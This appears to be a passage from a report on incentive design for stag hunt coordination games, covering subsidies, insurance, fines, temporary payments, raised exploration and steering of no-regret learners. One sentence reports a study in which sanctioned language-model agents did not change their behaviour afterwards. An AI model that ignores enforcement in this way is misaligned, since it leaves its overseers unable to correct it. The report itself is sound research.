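*The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) reports an experiment that comes close to testing insurance and penalties separately. In the main treatment, 70 students played 16 stag hunts at once for 15 rounds, with a new partner each round. Two stag hunters always earned 90 each, and two hare hunters 60 each. The games differed in what a lone stag hunter earned and in what a hare hunter earned against a stag hunter.

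When hare against stag paid 65, raising the lone stag hunter's payoff had the same effect on the game as insurance:

| Payoff to a lone stag hunter | Tipping point | Stag choices in round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 10% |
| 20 | 62% | 20% |
| 30 | 55% | 36% |
| 40 | 44% | 84% |

Lowering the payoff for deserting a stag hunter had a similar effect. With the lone stag hunter's payoff at 10, cutting the deserter's payoff from 65 to 25 lowered the tipping point to 43%, and 57% of choices in the last round were stag. Across all 16 games, a lower tipping point made little difference until it fell below one half. Below that, the share of stag choices rose steeply as the tipping point fell.

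A small payment may be worth making even if it doesn't take the tipping point below one half. When other students played a single game instead of 16, they hunted stag much more often, including in a game with a tipping point of 62%. In the eight earlier experiments that Dal Bó and colleagues pooled, some groups reached full cooperation with tipping points above one half. All of these people were new to each other, and between 39% and 84% of those in the main treatment chose stag in the first round, depending on the game. The experiment shows which way a mixed population goes, but it doesn't test whether the same payments would move one that had already settled on hare.

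The closest thing to a direct test of insurance comes from crowdfunding. The economist Alex Tabarrok devised the "dominant assurance contract" in 1998, according to Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026). People pledge money to a project, and if the pledges fall short of the target, they get their money back plus a bonus. If nobody else pledges, the refund alone makes pledging no worse than staying out, like insurance of exactly 2 in the running example, and the bonus makes pledging strictly better.

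Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, tested refund bonuses with groups of ten students who had two minutes to pledge a total of 300 experimental dollars. If the project was funded, each student received a privately known value of between 20 and 100, whether or not they had contributed. Students could therefore free-ride on a success, which makes the task harder than a stag hunt. Groups funded 43.5% of projects with refunds only, 60.5% with a 20% bonus on failure, and 67.0% when only pledges in the first minute earned the bonus. Failed campaigns missed the target by an average of 29 and 50 dollars with the two types of bonus, compared with 86 without a bonus.

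Cason and colleagues compare the bonus to deposit insurance, which never pays out if it succeeds in stopping bank runs. In the experiment, the bonuses did pay out because a third or more of the campaigns offering them still failed, though the extra successes could cover the cost. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) describes a later experiment, which found that refund bonuses also help when a project needs many separate owners to agree to sell their assets.

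### Partial subsidies and unequal ones

A subsidy of 2 for everyone removes the all-hare equilibrium, but a smaller one may be enough. Heijmans (2023), in *Unraveling Coordination Problems*, asks how small a public subsidy can be if agents reason carefully about each other. Each agent in his model sees the value of stag with a small private error. An agent with a very favorable reading hunts stag whatever the others do. Agents with slightly less favorable readings know this, so they hunt stag too, and the same reasoning applies to lower and lower readings until a cutoff. An agent exactly at the cutoff thinks every possible number of other stag hunters is equally likely, and the subsidy only has to make stag worthwhile for that agent.

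With two players, the agent at the cutoff expects a stag partner half the time, so it needs a subsidy of 0.5, the same amount that brings the tipping point to one half. In the ten-player unanimity game, the agent at the cutoff puts the chance that all nine others join at one in ten. Stag is then worth 2 on average, against a certain 12 from hare, so the subsidy has to be 10. Partial subsidies therefore save a lot of money in pairs but almost none in large hunts that need everyone.

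Heijmans contrasts this with "divide and conquer" schemes, in which the planner ranks the agents and pays each one just enough that it would hunt stag even if only the agents ranked above it did. In a pair, the planner pays 2 to one agent and nothing to the other, which joins because it knows the first will. In a large population, an agent with a share x of the population ranked above it needs a payment of 2 − 3x, and the last third needs nothing. The average payment is 2/3 per agent, a third of the cost of paying everyone 2, but identical agents receive very different amounts.

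The right scheme depends on how the agents make decisions. Both schemes need everyone to know the subsidies and to trust that others will respond to them. Agents that copy whoever earned more do neither. In an all-hare population with a subsidy of 0.5, a stag hunter earns 0.5 and a hare hunter earns 2, so these agents keep hunting hare. Divide and conquer works better with them because the planner can pay the first group directly and let the rest respond to the stag hunters they meet. The planner has to keep paying the first group until the others have switched to stag.

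### Fining deserters and compensating their partners

A planner can also fine only agents that hunt hare while their partner hunts stag. This lowers only c, so a fine of p gives a tipping point of 2/(3 + p), the same formula as for the success bonus. The fine has the same weakness as the bonus, since nobody incurs it when everyone hunts hare. Unlike the bonus, it costs nothing when everyone hunts stag.

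The fine has a larger effect if it goes to the partner. If a deserter has to hand over t, the deserter gets 3 − t and the lone stag hunter gets t. This changes both payoff differences and moves the tipping point to (2 − t)/3. If the two split the 3 equally, the tipping point drops to 1/6. If the deserter hands over slightly more than 2, all-hare is no longer an equilibrium, and the planner pays only for enforcement.

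Ke, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Punishment in Social Dilemmas*, analyse punishment that strengthens when hare is common and weakens as stag spreads. At full strength, a deserter loses everything it gained above the payoff for mutual hare hunting, and its partner receives a share η of that amount. In their stag hunt, each agent gets 0 if both hunt hare and 1 if both hunt stag, while a deserter gets 0.9 and a lone stag hunter gets −0.6. With η = 0.2, the partner receives 0.18, which doesn't cover its loss of 0.6, so all-hare stays stable even under full punishment. With η = 0.8, the partner receives 0.72, so all-hare becomes unstable and the population moves to all-stag.

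This scheme works less well in the running example. A deserter gains only 1 over the payoff when both hunt hare, while a lone stag hunter loses 2, so giving the stag hunter the whole fine can't cover the loss. Full punishment lowers the tipping point from 2/3 to 1/3, but all-hare remains stable at any η.

In the stag hunts that Ke and colleagues plot, punishment grows only while fewer than half the agents hunt stag. In the running example, a population that starts with 60% hunting stag and little punishment would slide to 50% before punishment began to build. It can recover only if punishment becomes strong enough before the share hunting stag falls below one third. A planner who expects this would do better to start with strong punishment and let it weaken.

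Redistribution can in theory remove the all-hare equilibrium on a balanced budget, but in an experiment with learning agents it worked less reliably than unrestricted rewards and punishments. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, trained pairs of simple learners on a stag hunt with payoffs 3, 0, 2 and 1, where the tipping point is one half. Each learner started out hunting stag 25% of the time. A separate "planning agent" learned to hand out rewards and punishments after seeing what the two had done. This raised the share of pairs that ended up hunting stag together from 0.004% to 99.1%. When the planning agent could only move rewards from one learner to the other, the figure was 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 45.3 points across ten runs.

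Under the same restriction, cooperation was 91.4% in a prisoner's dilemma and 98.9% in Chicken, a game like the Snowdrift game, so redistribution worked worst in the stag hunt. Baumann hypothesizes that neither player in a stag hunt wants a mismatched outcome anyway, so the most effective intervention is to lower the payoffs when both hunt hare and raise them when both hunt stag. Transfers can't do this, because whatever one player gains the other loses.

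This only partly explains why redistribution is harder. In Baumann's game, a transfer of t from the deserter to the lone stag hunter moves the tipping point to (1 − t)/2, so any transfer above 1 removes the all-hare equilibrium, and his planning agent could assign up to 3. Seven runs near 99% and three near zero would produce exactly the reported mean and spread, so the planning agent seems to have found the right transfer in most runs and missed it in a few, perhaps because mismatched pairs became rare as the learners drifted toward hare. Learning the right transfer is harder than announcing it, which a planner who already knows the payoffs could do.

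### Gaming, enforcement and unknown payoffs

Agents may try to collect a payment without hunting stag. Suppose the planner pays stag hunters 2.5 when their partner hunts hare. An agent whose partner hunts hare then gets 2.5 by hunting stag. If it hunts hare and pretends to hunt stag, it gets 2 from the hare, plus the 2.5 if the planner doesn't catch it. Hunting stag therefore has a higher expected payoff only if the planner catches more than 80% of pretenders.

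Raising the insurance to 4 lowers the required detection rate to 50%, but raising it too far could tempt two agents to stage failures together. If they agree that one will hunt stag and the other hare, they earn a total of 3 plus the insurance, compared with 8 from hunting stag together. The insurance therefore has to stay below 5, which means the planner still has to catch at least 40% of pretenders. *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* gives a similar limit for crowdfunding. If the total bonus pool doesn't exceed the net value of the project, then in equilibrium people always fund the project and never collect the bonus.

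People can also game the timing of a bonus. When Cason and colleagues paid the bonus on pledges made at any time, contributors waited and then rushed to pledge in the last seconds, which caused some campaigns to fail. Limiting the bonus to the first minute led people to pledge earlier and reduced the amount paid out.

Penalties depend on the planner identifying hare hunters correctly. If it catches 60% of them and wrongly fines 10% of stag hunters, a fine of 1 has the same effect on incentives as a fine of 0.5 with perfect identification. Even when everyone hunts stag, each agent loses an average of 0.1 per round to mistaken fines. The fine would have to be 4 to remove all-hare as an equilibrium. Some agents may not respond to fines at all. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) tested their own company's enforcement protocol in *Guardrails Between Agents* and found that sanctions didn't change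 how the sanctioned language-model agents behaved afterwards.

Subsidies and penalties also stop being equivalent when agents can leave. A penalty of 2.5 reduces the all-hare payoff to −0.5, and an agent with any better option elsewhere will quit instead of switching to stag. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (Ogbo, Song and Han, 2025) models firms that can choose whether to join an agreement to coordinate. For the same budget, rewarding firms that kept the agreement always produced more coordination than punishing firms that broke it. The game rewards firms for choosing different technologies, so it isn't a stag hunt, but the reason for the result probably carries over. Rewards for keeping an agreement also encourage agents to join it, and punishments for breaking it discourage them from joining.

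The planner may also be wrong about the payoffs, and a payment large enough to remove all-hare as an equilibrium can then move the population to a worse outcome. Suppose a shared stag turns out to be worth 1.5 instead of 4, so that everyone is better off hunting hare for 2. A subsidy of 2.5 makes stag the better choice whatever the partner does, so the population moves to all-stag and the planner pays 2.5 per agent for a worse result. A subsidy of 0.5 would have left the population in all-hare, the better outcome.

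This is why Heijmans argues for moderation when the planner doesn't know which outcome is best. He cites the US Navy's Hyman Rickover, whose preference for light-water reactors in the early years of nuclear power helped make them the dominant design, although there is now evidence that two competing designs were better.

Insurance does less damage when the planner is wrong to promote stag hunting. With a shared stag worth 1.5, insurance of 2.5 leaves a stable mix in which a quarter of the agents hunt stag, mostly to collect the payment. The planner pays about 0.5 per agent per round, and the continuing claims are a fairly clear sign that stag isn't worth hunting.

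Agents who don't know the payoffs can also learn about them from an offer of insurance. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas argue in *Signaling Quality* (2024) that entrepreneurs with strong projects are more willing to offer refund bonuses because they are less likely to pay them. Investors who understand this treat the offer as evidence that the project is strong. The signal works only if the party making the offer knows more than the agents and pays for failures with its own money.

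## Raising incentives or exploration for a while and then withdrawing them

A planner who subsidises stag hunting can stop paying once the population has crossed the tipping point, because the population will then move to all-stag and stay there without the subsidy. Physicists and economists call it hysteresis when a state outlasts its cause.

Temporarily making the agents experiment more can also have a lasting effect, and the extra experimentation itself favours neither action. But in the running example it leads to the defection equilibrium unless the planner also adds a small subsidy.

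### A temporary subsidy, step by step

Suppose the planner slowly raises a subsidy s for hunting stag from zero in an all-hare population. A lone stag hunter earns s and a hare hunter earns 2, so nothing changes until s passes 2, when the population moves to all-stag. If the planner then lowers s back to zero, the population stays at all-stag. An agent that switches to hare earns 3 instead of 4 + s, so switching lowers its payoff for any s above −1. The planner would have to tax stag hunting by more than 1 to undo the change. For any s between −1 and 2, both states are stable, and the population's history determines which one it is in.

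With a subsidy of 2.5, the replicator equation becomes x' = x(1 − x)(3x + 0.5). Starting from 1% stag hunters, the share takes 3.9 units of time to reach 10%, at a cost of only 0.36 per agent, because the planner has few stag hunters to pay. It takes another 2.1 units to reach two thirds and costs a further 1.52. The outcome then depends on when the planner stops:

| Subsidy ends at | Time taken | Cost per agent | What happens next |
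|---|---|---|---|
| 60% stag | 5.93 | 1.70 | falls back to 1% within 4.6 units |
| 66.7% stag | 6.05 | 1.89 | balanced on the tipping point |
| 70% stag | 6.11 | 1.99 | reaches 99% after 6.6 more units |
| 80% stag | 6.31 | 2.36 | reaches 99% after 4.2 more units |
| 99% stag | 7.28 | 4.62 | already there |

Stopping at 60% saves 0.19 per agent compared with stopping at two thirds, but wastes the 1.70 already spent. The share is rising so fast at this stage that it reaches two thirds only about an eighth of a time unit after 60%. A planner who estimates the share from a sample of 100 agents, with a margin of error of about 9 points, should probably wait until the estimate is near 80%.

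A larger subsidy also costs less in total, because the number of stag hunters grows faster and the planner can stop paying sooner. A subsidy of 2.1 takes 15.4 units of time to bring the population to two thirds stag hunters and costs 2.62 per agent, while one of 5 takes 1.5 units and costs 1.32.

Insurance loses its cost advantage if the planner stops paying at the tipping point. Insurance of 2.5 takes 9 units of time to bring the share of cooperators to two thirds and costs 2.50 by then, compared with 1.89 for the subsidy. Insurance still suits a planner who can't observe that share and may keep paying for too long.

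When to end a subsidy also depends on how the agents learn. If each agent samples five others, the tipping point is 87% cooperation, so a subsidy that ends at 80% fails. If each samples only two, no temporary subsidy is enough.

### Temporary bonuses in the laboratory

Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, tested whether temporarily raising a bonus can get groups that have failed to cooperate to start cooperating. They put students into "firms" of four that stayed together for 30 rounds. In each round, every employee chose an effort of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 and earned 200, minus 5 times their own effort, plus a bonus rate times the lowest effort in the firm. At the starting bonus rate of 6, everyone earned 240 if all four chose 40 and 200 if all four chose 0. An employee who chose 40 while somebody else chose 0 earned nothing.

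This is a stag hunt that requires unanimity, with several levels of effort. Raising effort pays only if the chance that all three colleagues follow is at least 5 divided by the bonus rate. If the colleagues choose independently, each of them has to be 94% likely to follow at a rate of 6, 79% at a rate of 10 and 71% at a rate of 14. (The working paper prints 76% for the last figure, but its payoffs imply 71%.)

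After ten rounds at the low rate, 45 of the 58 firms had at least one employee choosing zero effort. Brandts and Cooper then raised the rate to 8, 10 or 14 for ten rounds in most firms and left it at 6 in the rest. Of the 38 firms that had an employee at zero when their rate went up, 15 had all four employees choosing an effort of 40 by round 20, while 11 still had at least one at zero. The firms whose rate stayed at 6 didn't improve, even though the experimenters paused and announced the rate again, so a fresh start alone was not enough.

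The size of the raise made little difference. Among the firms that started from zero, 8 of 14 reached full effort with a rate of 8 or 10, compared with 7 of 24 with a rate of 14. Success depended more on how many employees raised their effort by at least two levels in the first round of the new rate.

Replicator dynamics would not have predicted any of these recoveries, because the raise is a success bonus and pays nothing while the group's lowest effort is zero. Brandts and Cooper argue that the employees took the raise as a cue to change together. They fitted a model of noisy best replies and two learning models to the data, and none reproduced the strong response to the raise. People who know the payoffs and can see each other's choices can evidently escape low effort with a smaller payment than simple learners need, at least in groups of four.

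For the last ten rounds, Brandts and Cooper cut the bonus rate in some of the firms that had been getting 14. Average minimum effort rose when they cut the rate to 10. When they cut it back to 6, minimum effort fell sharply, though not to its original level. Eight of the ten firms cut to 6 had minimum effort above the lowest possible level before the cut, and four of them maintained it. In two of those four, nobody reduced effort, and in the other two, somebody did but their colleagues held steady and the firm recovered. In each of the four firms that declined, at least one other employee responded to the first reduction in effort by reducing their own.

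These results fit the tipping points. Cooperation can collapse after a single defection in a firm whose employees each need to be 94% sure of one another, while a firm whose employees need to be 79% sure can tolerate more doubt. In a large population playing the running example in pairs, one defector changes the share of stag hunters only slightly, so cooperation should survive withdrawal more easily than it did at a rate of 6.

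Romero (2011), in *The Effect of Hysteresis on Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, tested whether history matters when the payoffs are the same. Groups of four chose between high and low effort for 60 rounds, and each person earned the group's lowest effort (6 or 1.5 dollars) minus a cost rate times their own effort. For 16 groups, the cost rate started at 1.05, where low effort is better whatever the others do, fell gradually to −0.05, where high effort is always better, and then rose again. When the cost rate passed 0.5, groups achieved high effort in 13% of rounds on the way down and 69% on the way up.

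Another 16 groups went through the costs in the opposite order. At a cost of 0.5, they achieved high effort in 85% of rounds before the expensive period and 56% after it. Cooperation was therefore fairly persistent. At a cost of 0.99, two thirds of the participants still chose high effort, although it could earn them only 4 cents more than low effort and would cost them more than 4 dollars if one partner chose low effort.

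In other experiments, the gains were less persistent. In *Solving coordination failure with “all-or-none” group-level incentives*, Hamman, Rick and Weber (2007) also let groups settle on the worst outcome, then introduced temporary flat rewards or penalties. They tried large and nominal amounts, and tied the incentives to either the best outcome alone or several outcomes. All of these incentives improved coordination while they lasted, but groups tended to return to the inefficient outcome afterward.

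One reason may be how people interpret subsidised cooperation. Gong, Heal and colleagues (2011), in *Facilitating Pareto-Optimal Coordination by Subsidies in Deterministic and Stochastic Payoff Settings*, gave 48 groups of six a choice modelled on airlines deciding whether to screen luggage. Paying 32 tokens for protection lowered every group member's risk of losing 100 tokens, but was worth it for a player only if at least four of the other five also paid. In the subsidised groups, two of the six players got a 22-token discount for 20 rounds. The discount made protection the better choice for those two, but two buyers were too few to make it worthwhile for the other four.

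The subsidy usually improved coordination anyway. After it ended, cooperation continued in most groups that faced random losses but declined in groups that faced certain losses of the same average size. Gong and colleagues suggest that in the second case the subsidy crowded out other reasons to cooperate. Players who believe their partners protected themselves only for the discount will expect them to stop when it ends, and that expectation alone can return the group to defection.

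None of this guarantees that cooperation will last after a payment ends, even if everyone is cooperating when it does. The experiments also used small groups of four or six people who met repeatedly. In Brandts and Cooper's design, employees didn't know in advance that the bonus would be cut, so the results may not carry over to a subsidy with a published end date.

### Raising exploration instead of paying

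A planner who can't pay agents to prefer one action may still be able to make them experiment more with both. In Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, an agent keeps a score for each action and moves that score towards the payoffs the action earns. It picks actions at random but favours those with higher scores, and the temperature, T, sets how strongly. At T = 0 the agent always picks the action with the higher score, and at a very high T it picks each action about half the time.

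For a large population in the running example, the continuous version of this rule is

x' = x(1 − x)[3x − 2 − T ln(x / (1 − x))].

Without the last term, this is the replicator equation. The logarithm is positive when more than half the agents hunt stag and negative when fewer do, so exploration pushes the population towards an even split. Resting points are the shares of stag hunters at which this push offsets the difference in payoffs.

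Leonardos, Sakos and colleagues (2020), in *Catastrophe by Design in Population Games*, use these dynamics to move a population off a wasteful technology. If everyone uses the wasteful technology, each agent earns 1 − γ, where γ is its extra cost. If everyone uses the efficient one, each earns 1. Writing w for the share using the wasteful technology, they get

w' = w(1 − w)[2w − (1 + γ) − T ln(w / (1 − w))].

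Without exploration, w has stable resting points at 0 and 1 and an unstable one at (1 + γ)/2. The population starts at w = 1, and the planner raises the temperature T. Some agents then try the efficient technology, so the upper resting point drops below 1, while the unstable point rises. At a critical temperature the two meet and disappear in a fold (saddle-node) bifurcation. Above that temperature the only remaining resting point is below one half, so the population moves there.

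In the example that Leonardos and colleagues plot, a slight increase in the temperature T past the fold cuts the wasteful technology's share of the population from 69% to 15%. The planner can then return T to zero. The population is already in the efficient technology's basin of attraction, so it goes on to adopt that technology completely.

Working backwards from the 69% gives a critical temperature of about 0.43 and a γ of about 0.04. Without exploration, the efficient technology would need 48% of the population to take over, but with exploration the jump begins when it has only 31%. Leonardos and colleagues also prove that the method still works under bounded disturbances to the dynamics and under stronger network effects, where an action's value grows more than proportionally with its number of users.

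A planner who can't change the agents' temperature T directly can instead put a flat tax on everything they earn, because scaling down all payoffs by the same factor has the same effect on choices as raising T. But the required tax can be very high. Making agents with a temperature of 0.1 behave as if it were 0.6 would take a tax of 83%.

Yang, Piliouras and Basanta (2018), in *Bifurcation Mechanism Design*, call such schemes hysteresis mechanisms and point out that the planner's total effort is finite. In their example, two players earn 10 and 2 if both choose the first action, 5 and 4 if both choose the second, and nothing if they differ. The players start near the outcome where both choose the second action. If the planner raises only the first player's temperature and then returns it to its old value, that player ends up choosing the first action 99.7% of the time.

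### Why exploration alone fails in a stag hunt

The efficient technology in Leonardos and colleagues' model is both risk dominant and payoff dominant, since its tipping point is below one half, whereas stag in the running example is only payoff dominant. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020) prove in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* that a symmetric two-player game like the running example has no resting point between one half and the tipping point at any temperature. As an all-hare population explores more, its share of stag players therefore approaches one half from below. When exploration falls again, that share is still below the tipping point of two thirds, so the population returns to all-hare.

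Leonardos and Piliouras also simulate two learners in a stag hunt with payoffs 3, 0, 2 and 1.5, where the tipping point is 60% stag. The learners begin near all-stag, explore more for a while, and end up in all-hare. This happens even if only one of them explores enough. In games where the players disagree about which equilibrium is better, as in Yang and colleagues' example, the outcome can depend on who explores and when. In a stag hunt, both players prefer all-stag, but enough exploration always leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium, which is all-hare in this example.

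In the running example, the same calculation shows the share of stag hunters in an all-stag population falling gradually to 88% as T rises from zero. At T = 0.32 the population reaches a fold and the share drops to 0.2%. A developer who raises exploration in a cooperating population, perhaps to help it learn a new task, could end cooperation without changing any payoff.

A small subsidy can reverse the direction. With a subsidy of 0.6, the tipping point is 47%, so stag becomes risk dominant. A population that starts in all-hare then settles at these shares of stag hunters:

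| Temperature | No subsidy | Subsidy of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 4% | 89% |
| 1 | 20% | 60% |
| 2 | 40% | 52% |

With the subsidy, the fold is at T = 0.59, where the share playing stag jumps from 27% to about 89%. Lowering T from there brings the population to all-stag. Without the subsidy there is no jump, and lowering T returns the population to all-hare. A subsidy of 0.6 also leaves an all-hare population unchanged if nobody explores, so neither measure works alone.

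The planner can also delay the subsidy until exploration starts to fall. At T = 10 without a subsidy, 48.6% of agents hunt stag, only 2 points above the subsidised tipping point. If the planner then cuts T to zero and at once starts paying 0.6, the share reaches two thirds after about 3.1 units of time. This costs 1.03 per agent, compared with 1.89 for the subsidy of 2.5. Because the margin is small, a population that stops exploring slightly too early would return to all-hare. Paying the subsidy during exploration as well costs more but leaves a wider margin.

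Exploration lowers the agents' average payoff only slightly here, if at all. The average is 3x² − x + 2, where x is the share of agents hunting stag. Its minimum is about 1.92, compared with 2 in all-hare, and it is 2.25 at an even split.

The planner has to lower exploration before ending the subsidy, because without the subsidy a mostly cooperating state exists only while T is below 0.32. If the planner ends the subsidy at T = 0.5, cooperation collapses even if nearly everyone was hunting stag.

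The simpler method of paying 2.5 for a while and then stopping has the same limit. If agents always explore at a temperature above 0.32, they will drift back to hare after any temporary payment, however many were hunting stag when it ended. The language models that Liu and colleagues tested may behave this way, since they responded only gradually to the share of stag hunters they saw. In the running example, an agent with the same average response would have a temperature of about 1.3, and a population of such agents would settle at about 30% stag hunters from any starting share.

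Leonardos and colleagues list laboratory and field tests of their mechanism as future work. Its predictions for people rely on the same model of noisy best replies that failed to reproduce how Brandts and Cooper's employees responded to a raise. The dynamics describe software agents much more closely when the developer sets their learning rule and temperature, and the developer can check the critical temperature in simulation before changing anything.

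## Payments that adjust to learning agents

With the subsidies described so far, the planner picks an amount, pays it until enough agents hunt stag, and stops. A planner can also adjust the payments each round according to what the agents do. Adjusting them can steer agents that don't follow replicator dynamics, and even agents whose payoffs or way of learning the planner doesn't know. But the planner has to observe the agents closely, and agents that understand the scheme may be able to exploit it.

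### The steering problem

Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, define the steering problem. A mediator outside the game watches the same agents play it for T rounds. Before each round, it sets how much it will pay each agent for every combination of actions, and it can't fine anyone. The mediator solves the problem if the average distance of play from a target equilibrium (here, all-stag) and the average amount the agents collect both go to zero as T grows. Payments offered for combinations that aren't played don't count toward that amount.

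Zhang and colleagues' only assumption about the agents is that they have no regret in the long run. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round. Suppose an agent hunts hare for 100 rounds while its partners hunt stag in 80 of them. It earns 80 × 3 + 20 × 2 = 280. Hunting stag throughout would have earned 320, so its regret is 40, or 0.4 per round. A no-regret learner's regret per round shrinks to zero whatever the others do. Many common learning algorithms have this property, with total regret growing no faster than the square root of the number of rounds.

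The assumption rules out agents that keep making the same mistake, but it allows everyone to keep hunting hare. Each agent then earns 2 per round and would have earned 0 by hunting stag, so nobody has any regret. It also allows a relapse. Agents that have hunted stag together for 1,000 rounds can all switch to hare at once without regret, because from then on a lone stag hunter would earn nothing. The assumption therefore doesn't guarantee the hysteresis that a temporary subsidy relies on.

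Zhang and colleagues use this freedom to prove that no fixed total budget can steer every group of no-regret agents. In the running example, the proof would go roughly as follows. The agents hunt hare whenever all-hare is an equilibrium under the promised payments. To break that equilibrium, the mediator must promise a lone stag hunter more than 2. Whenever it does, one agent hunts stag, the other hunts hare, the mediator pays, and both go back to hare. These rounds cause some regret, but a budget of B pays for fewer than B/2 of them, so the average regret still goes to zero. After the money runs out, the agents hunt hare forever.

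These agents are a worst case. The population in the previous section stayed in all-stag after the subsidy ended. But a mediator who knows only that the agents are no-regret learners must keep offering some payment indefinitely.

### A payment rule for simple games

The total payment has to grow, but the average payment per round can shrink to zero. Zhang and colleagues' rule for one-shot games assumes payoffs between 0 and 1. An agent that plays its target action receives a small bonus δ if everyone else does the same, and 1 + δ if anyone doesn't. An agent that plays anything else receives no payment.

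The promised 1 covers the most an agent could lose if someone else deserts. Monderer and Tennenholtz use this kind of promise to implement an equilibrium at zero cost, since the mediator pays only when somebody deserts. With the promise alone, however, a learner surrounded by hare hunters may have no reason to switch to hunting stag, and the bonus gives it one.

A larger bonus δ brings the agents to the target sooner but costs more in every later round. An agent loses at least δ in each round it ignores the target, so an agent with total regret R can do this in at most R/δ rounds. If R grows like √T over T rounds, the share of rounds off target is at most about 1/(δ√T), and the average payment is roughly δ plus that share. The two terms balance when δ is about T^(−1/4), and then the average payment and the distance from the target both shrink at that rate. Cutting the guaranteed average payment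 tenfold therefore takes 10,000 times as many rounds, and the total payment still grows like T^(3/4).

In the running example, the mediator can do better. A stag hunter whose partner also hunts stag already earns 1 more than a deserter would, so it doesn't need a bonus, and the mediator only has to insure failed hunts. With insurance of 3, a lone stag hunter gets 3 instead of the 2 from hunting hare. Hunting stag then pays exactly 1 more than hunting hare whatever the partner does. An agent's regret is therefore at least the number of times it has hunted hare, and the mediator pays 3 each time a stag hunter's partner deserts. If no agent's total regret ever exceeds 2√T, this gives the following limits:

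| Rounds | Hare choices per agent, at most | Average payment per agent per round, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 (20%) | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 200 (2%) | 0.06 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 (0.2%) | 0.006 |

Cutting the average payment tenfold now takes only 100 times as many rounds. This faster rate is possible because all-stag is a strict equilibrium, so a deserter loses something even without payments. The general rule is slower because it must also work for targets where a deserter would break even.

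The offer has to stay at full size, even though agents collect on it less and less often. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (2025) gives a two-player game in which information from the mediator, combined with payments whose average shrinks to zero, can't keep no-regret players at the target. To fix this, it proposes a constant payment for outcomes in which only one player takes the target action, the same outcomes in which insurance pays out.

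### When the mediator sees only the path of play

The outcome of a one-shot stag hunt shows what each agent did. But in a task with several steps, an agent that quits early can end the task before the others have acted, so the mediator never learns what they would have done. Zhang and colleagues use a stag hunt for n agents to show how much this matters.

In their game, an agent sometimes hunts alone and sometimes with everybody else, and it never knows which. There are n + 1 equally likely situations: one for each of the n agents hunting alone, and one for the joint hunt. An agent hunting alone earns 1/2 from hare and nothing from stag. In the joint hunt, the agents act one after another, starting with a random agent. The first to choose hare ends the hunt, and everyone gets nothing. If all choose stag, each earns 1.

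Suppose everyone is hunting hare and the mediator wants to reward an agent for trying stag. It can't pay for solo stag hunts, because solo hunts are just as common when everyone hunts stag, and the payments would never end. It can otherwise pay only in a joint hunt where the agent goes first and chooses stag, and the next agent chooses hare. This happens 1/n times as often as the agent's solo hunts, and the agent loses 1/2 in each solo hunt by choosing stag. The payment must therefore exceed n/2, which is 1.5 for three agents and 50 for a hundred, so no constant cap on the payment per round works for every group size.

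Zhang and colleagues avoid this by letting the cap on payments grow with the number of rounds, T. If the mediator sees nobody deserting, it pays everyone δ. If it sees someone deserting, it pays a large amount P to everyone else. With P growing like T^(1/8), play approaches the target at the rate T^(−1/4), but the bound on average payments shrinks only like T^(−1/8), so reducing it tenfold takes 100 million times as many rounds.

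These rates are worst-case guarantees, and the agents in the experiments were much easier to steer. In most of the games Zhang and colleagues tried, a fixed P of 8 or less was enough to bring a standard learning algorithm exactly to the target in a finite number of rounds.

### Agents that learn at an unknown speed

No-regret learning usually requires an agent to process its whole history, whereas people tend to give most weight to recent experience. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) therefore studies "Markovian" agents, whose next policy depends only on their current policy and the rewards, including the mediator's payments. In a stag hunt, an agent's policy is its probability of hunting stag, and replicator dynamics is one such learning rule.

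Because the agents' learning rule is the same at every step, the mediator can plan ahead. Huang and colleagues prove that if agents adjust roughly as in replicator dynamics, a mediator that knows the rule can bring them as close as it likes to its goal from any mixed starting point, given enough steps and large enough payments. The problem is harder if the mediator doesn't know the rule, because it can't reset real agents and try again. Huang and colleagues give it a list of candidate rules that includes the true one. The mediator trains on simulated agents that follow each candidate, looking for the strategy with the best average score. The score is the value of the final outcome minus the total payments.

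They tested this on a stag hunt with payoffs 5, 0, 4 and 2, which has the same tipping point of two thirds as the running example. The agents followed replicator dynamics, but their learning speed varied randomly around an average that could be either 0.7 or 1.0. The mediator had 500 steps, and a run counted as a success if the final outcome was within 0.01 of the best one. Averaged over 25 starting points, the results were:

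| Payment strategy | Slow learners: success | Slow learners: cost | Fast learners: success | Fast learners: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to slow learners | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Tuned to fast learners | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Infers the speed from play | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

The third strategy starts by treating both speeds as equally likely, updates the odds after every step, and bases its payments on those odds and the agents' current policies. At either speed, its costs are close to those of the strategy tuned for that speed.

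Assuming that agents learn fast when they learn slowly is the worse mistake, because the population usually fails to reach all-stag. The opposite mistake wastes 2.6. If both speeds are equally likely, always using the payments for slow learners succeeds more than 99% of the time at an average cost of 9.4, while inferring the speed succeeds 93% of the time at an average cost of 8.3. A planner who cares much more about reaching all-stag than about the cost may do best to assume that agents learn slowly.

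The 13% may understate how well the cheap strategy works, since a run could miss the 0.01 mark and still leave both agents past the tipping point, where they would reach all-stag unaided. The 87% is also a little lower than expected, because the two speeds are easy to tell apart. They differ by 0.3, and the random variation has a standard deviation of 0.3, which falls to 0.06 for the average speed over 25 steps. The remaining failures may come more from imperfect training of the strategy than from uncertainty about the agents.

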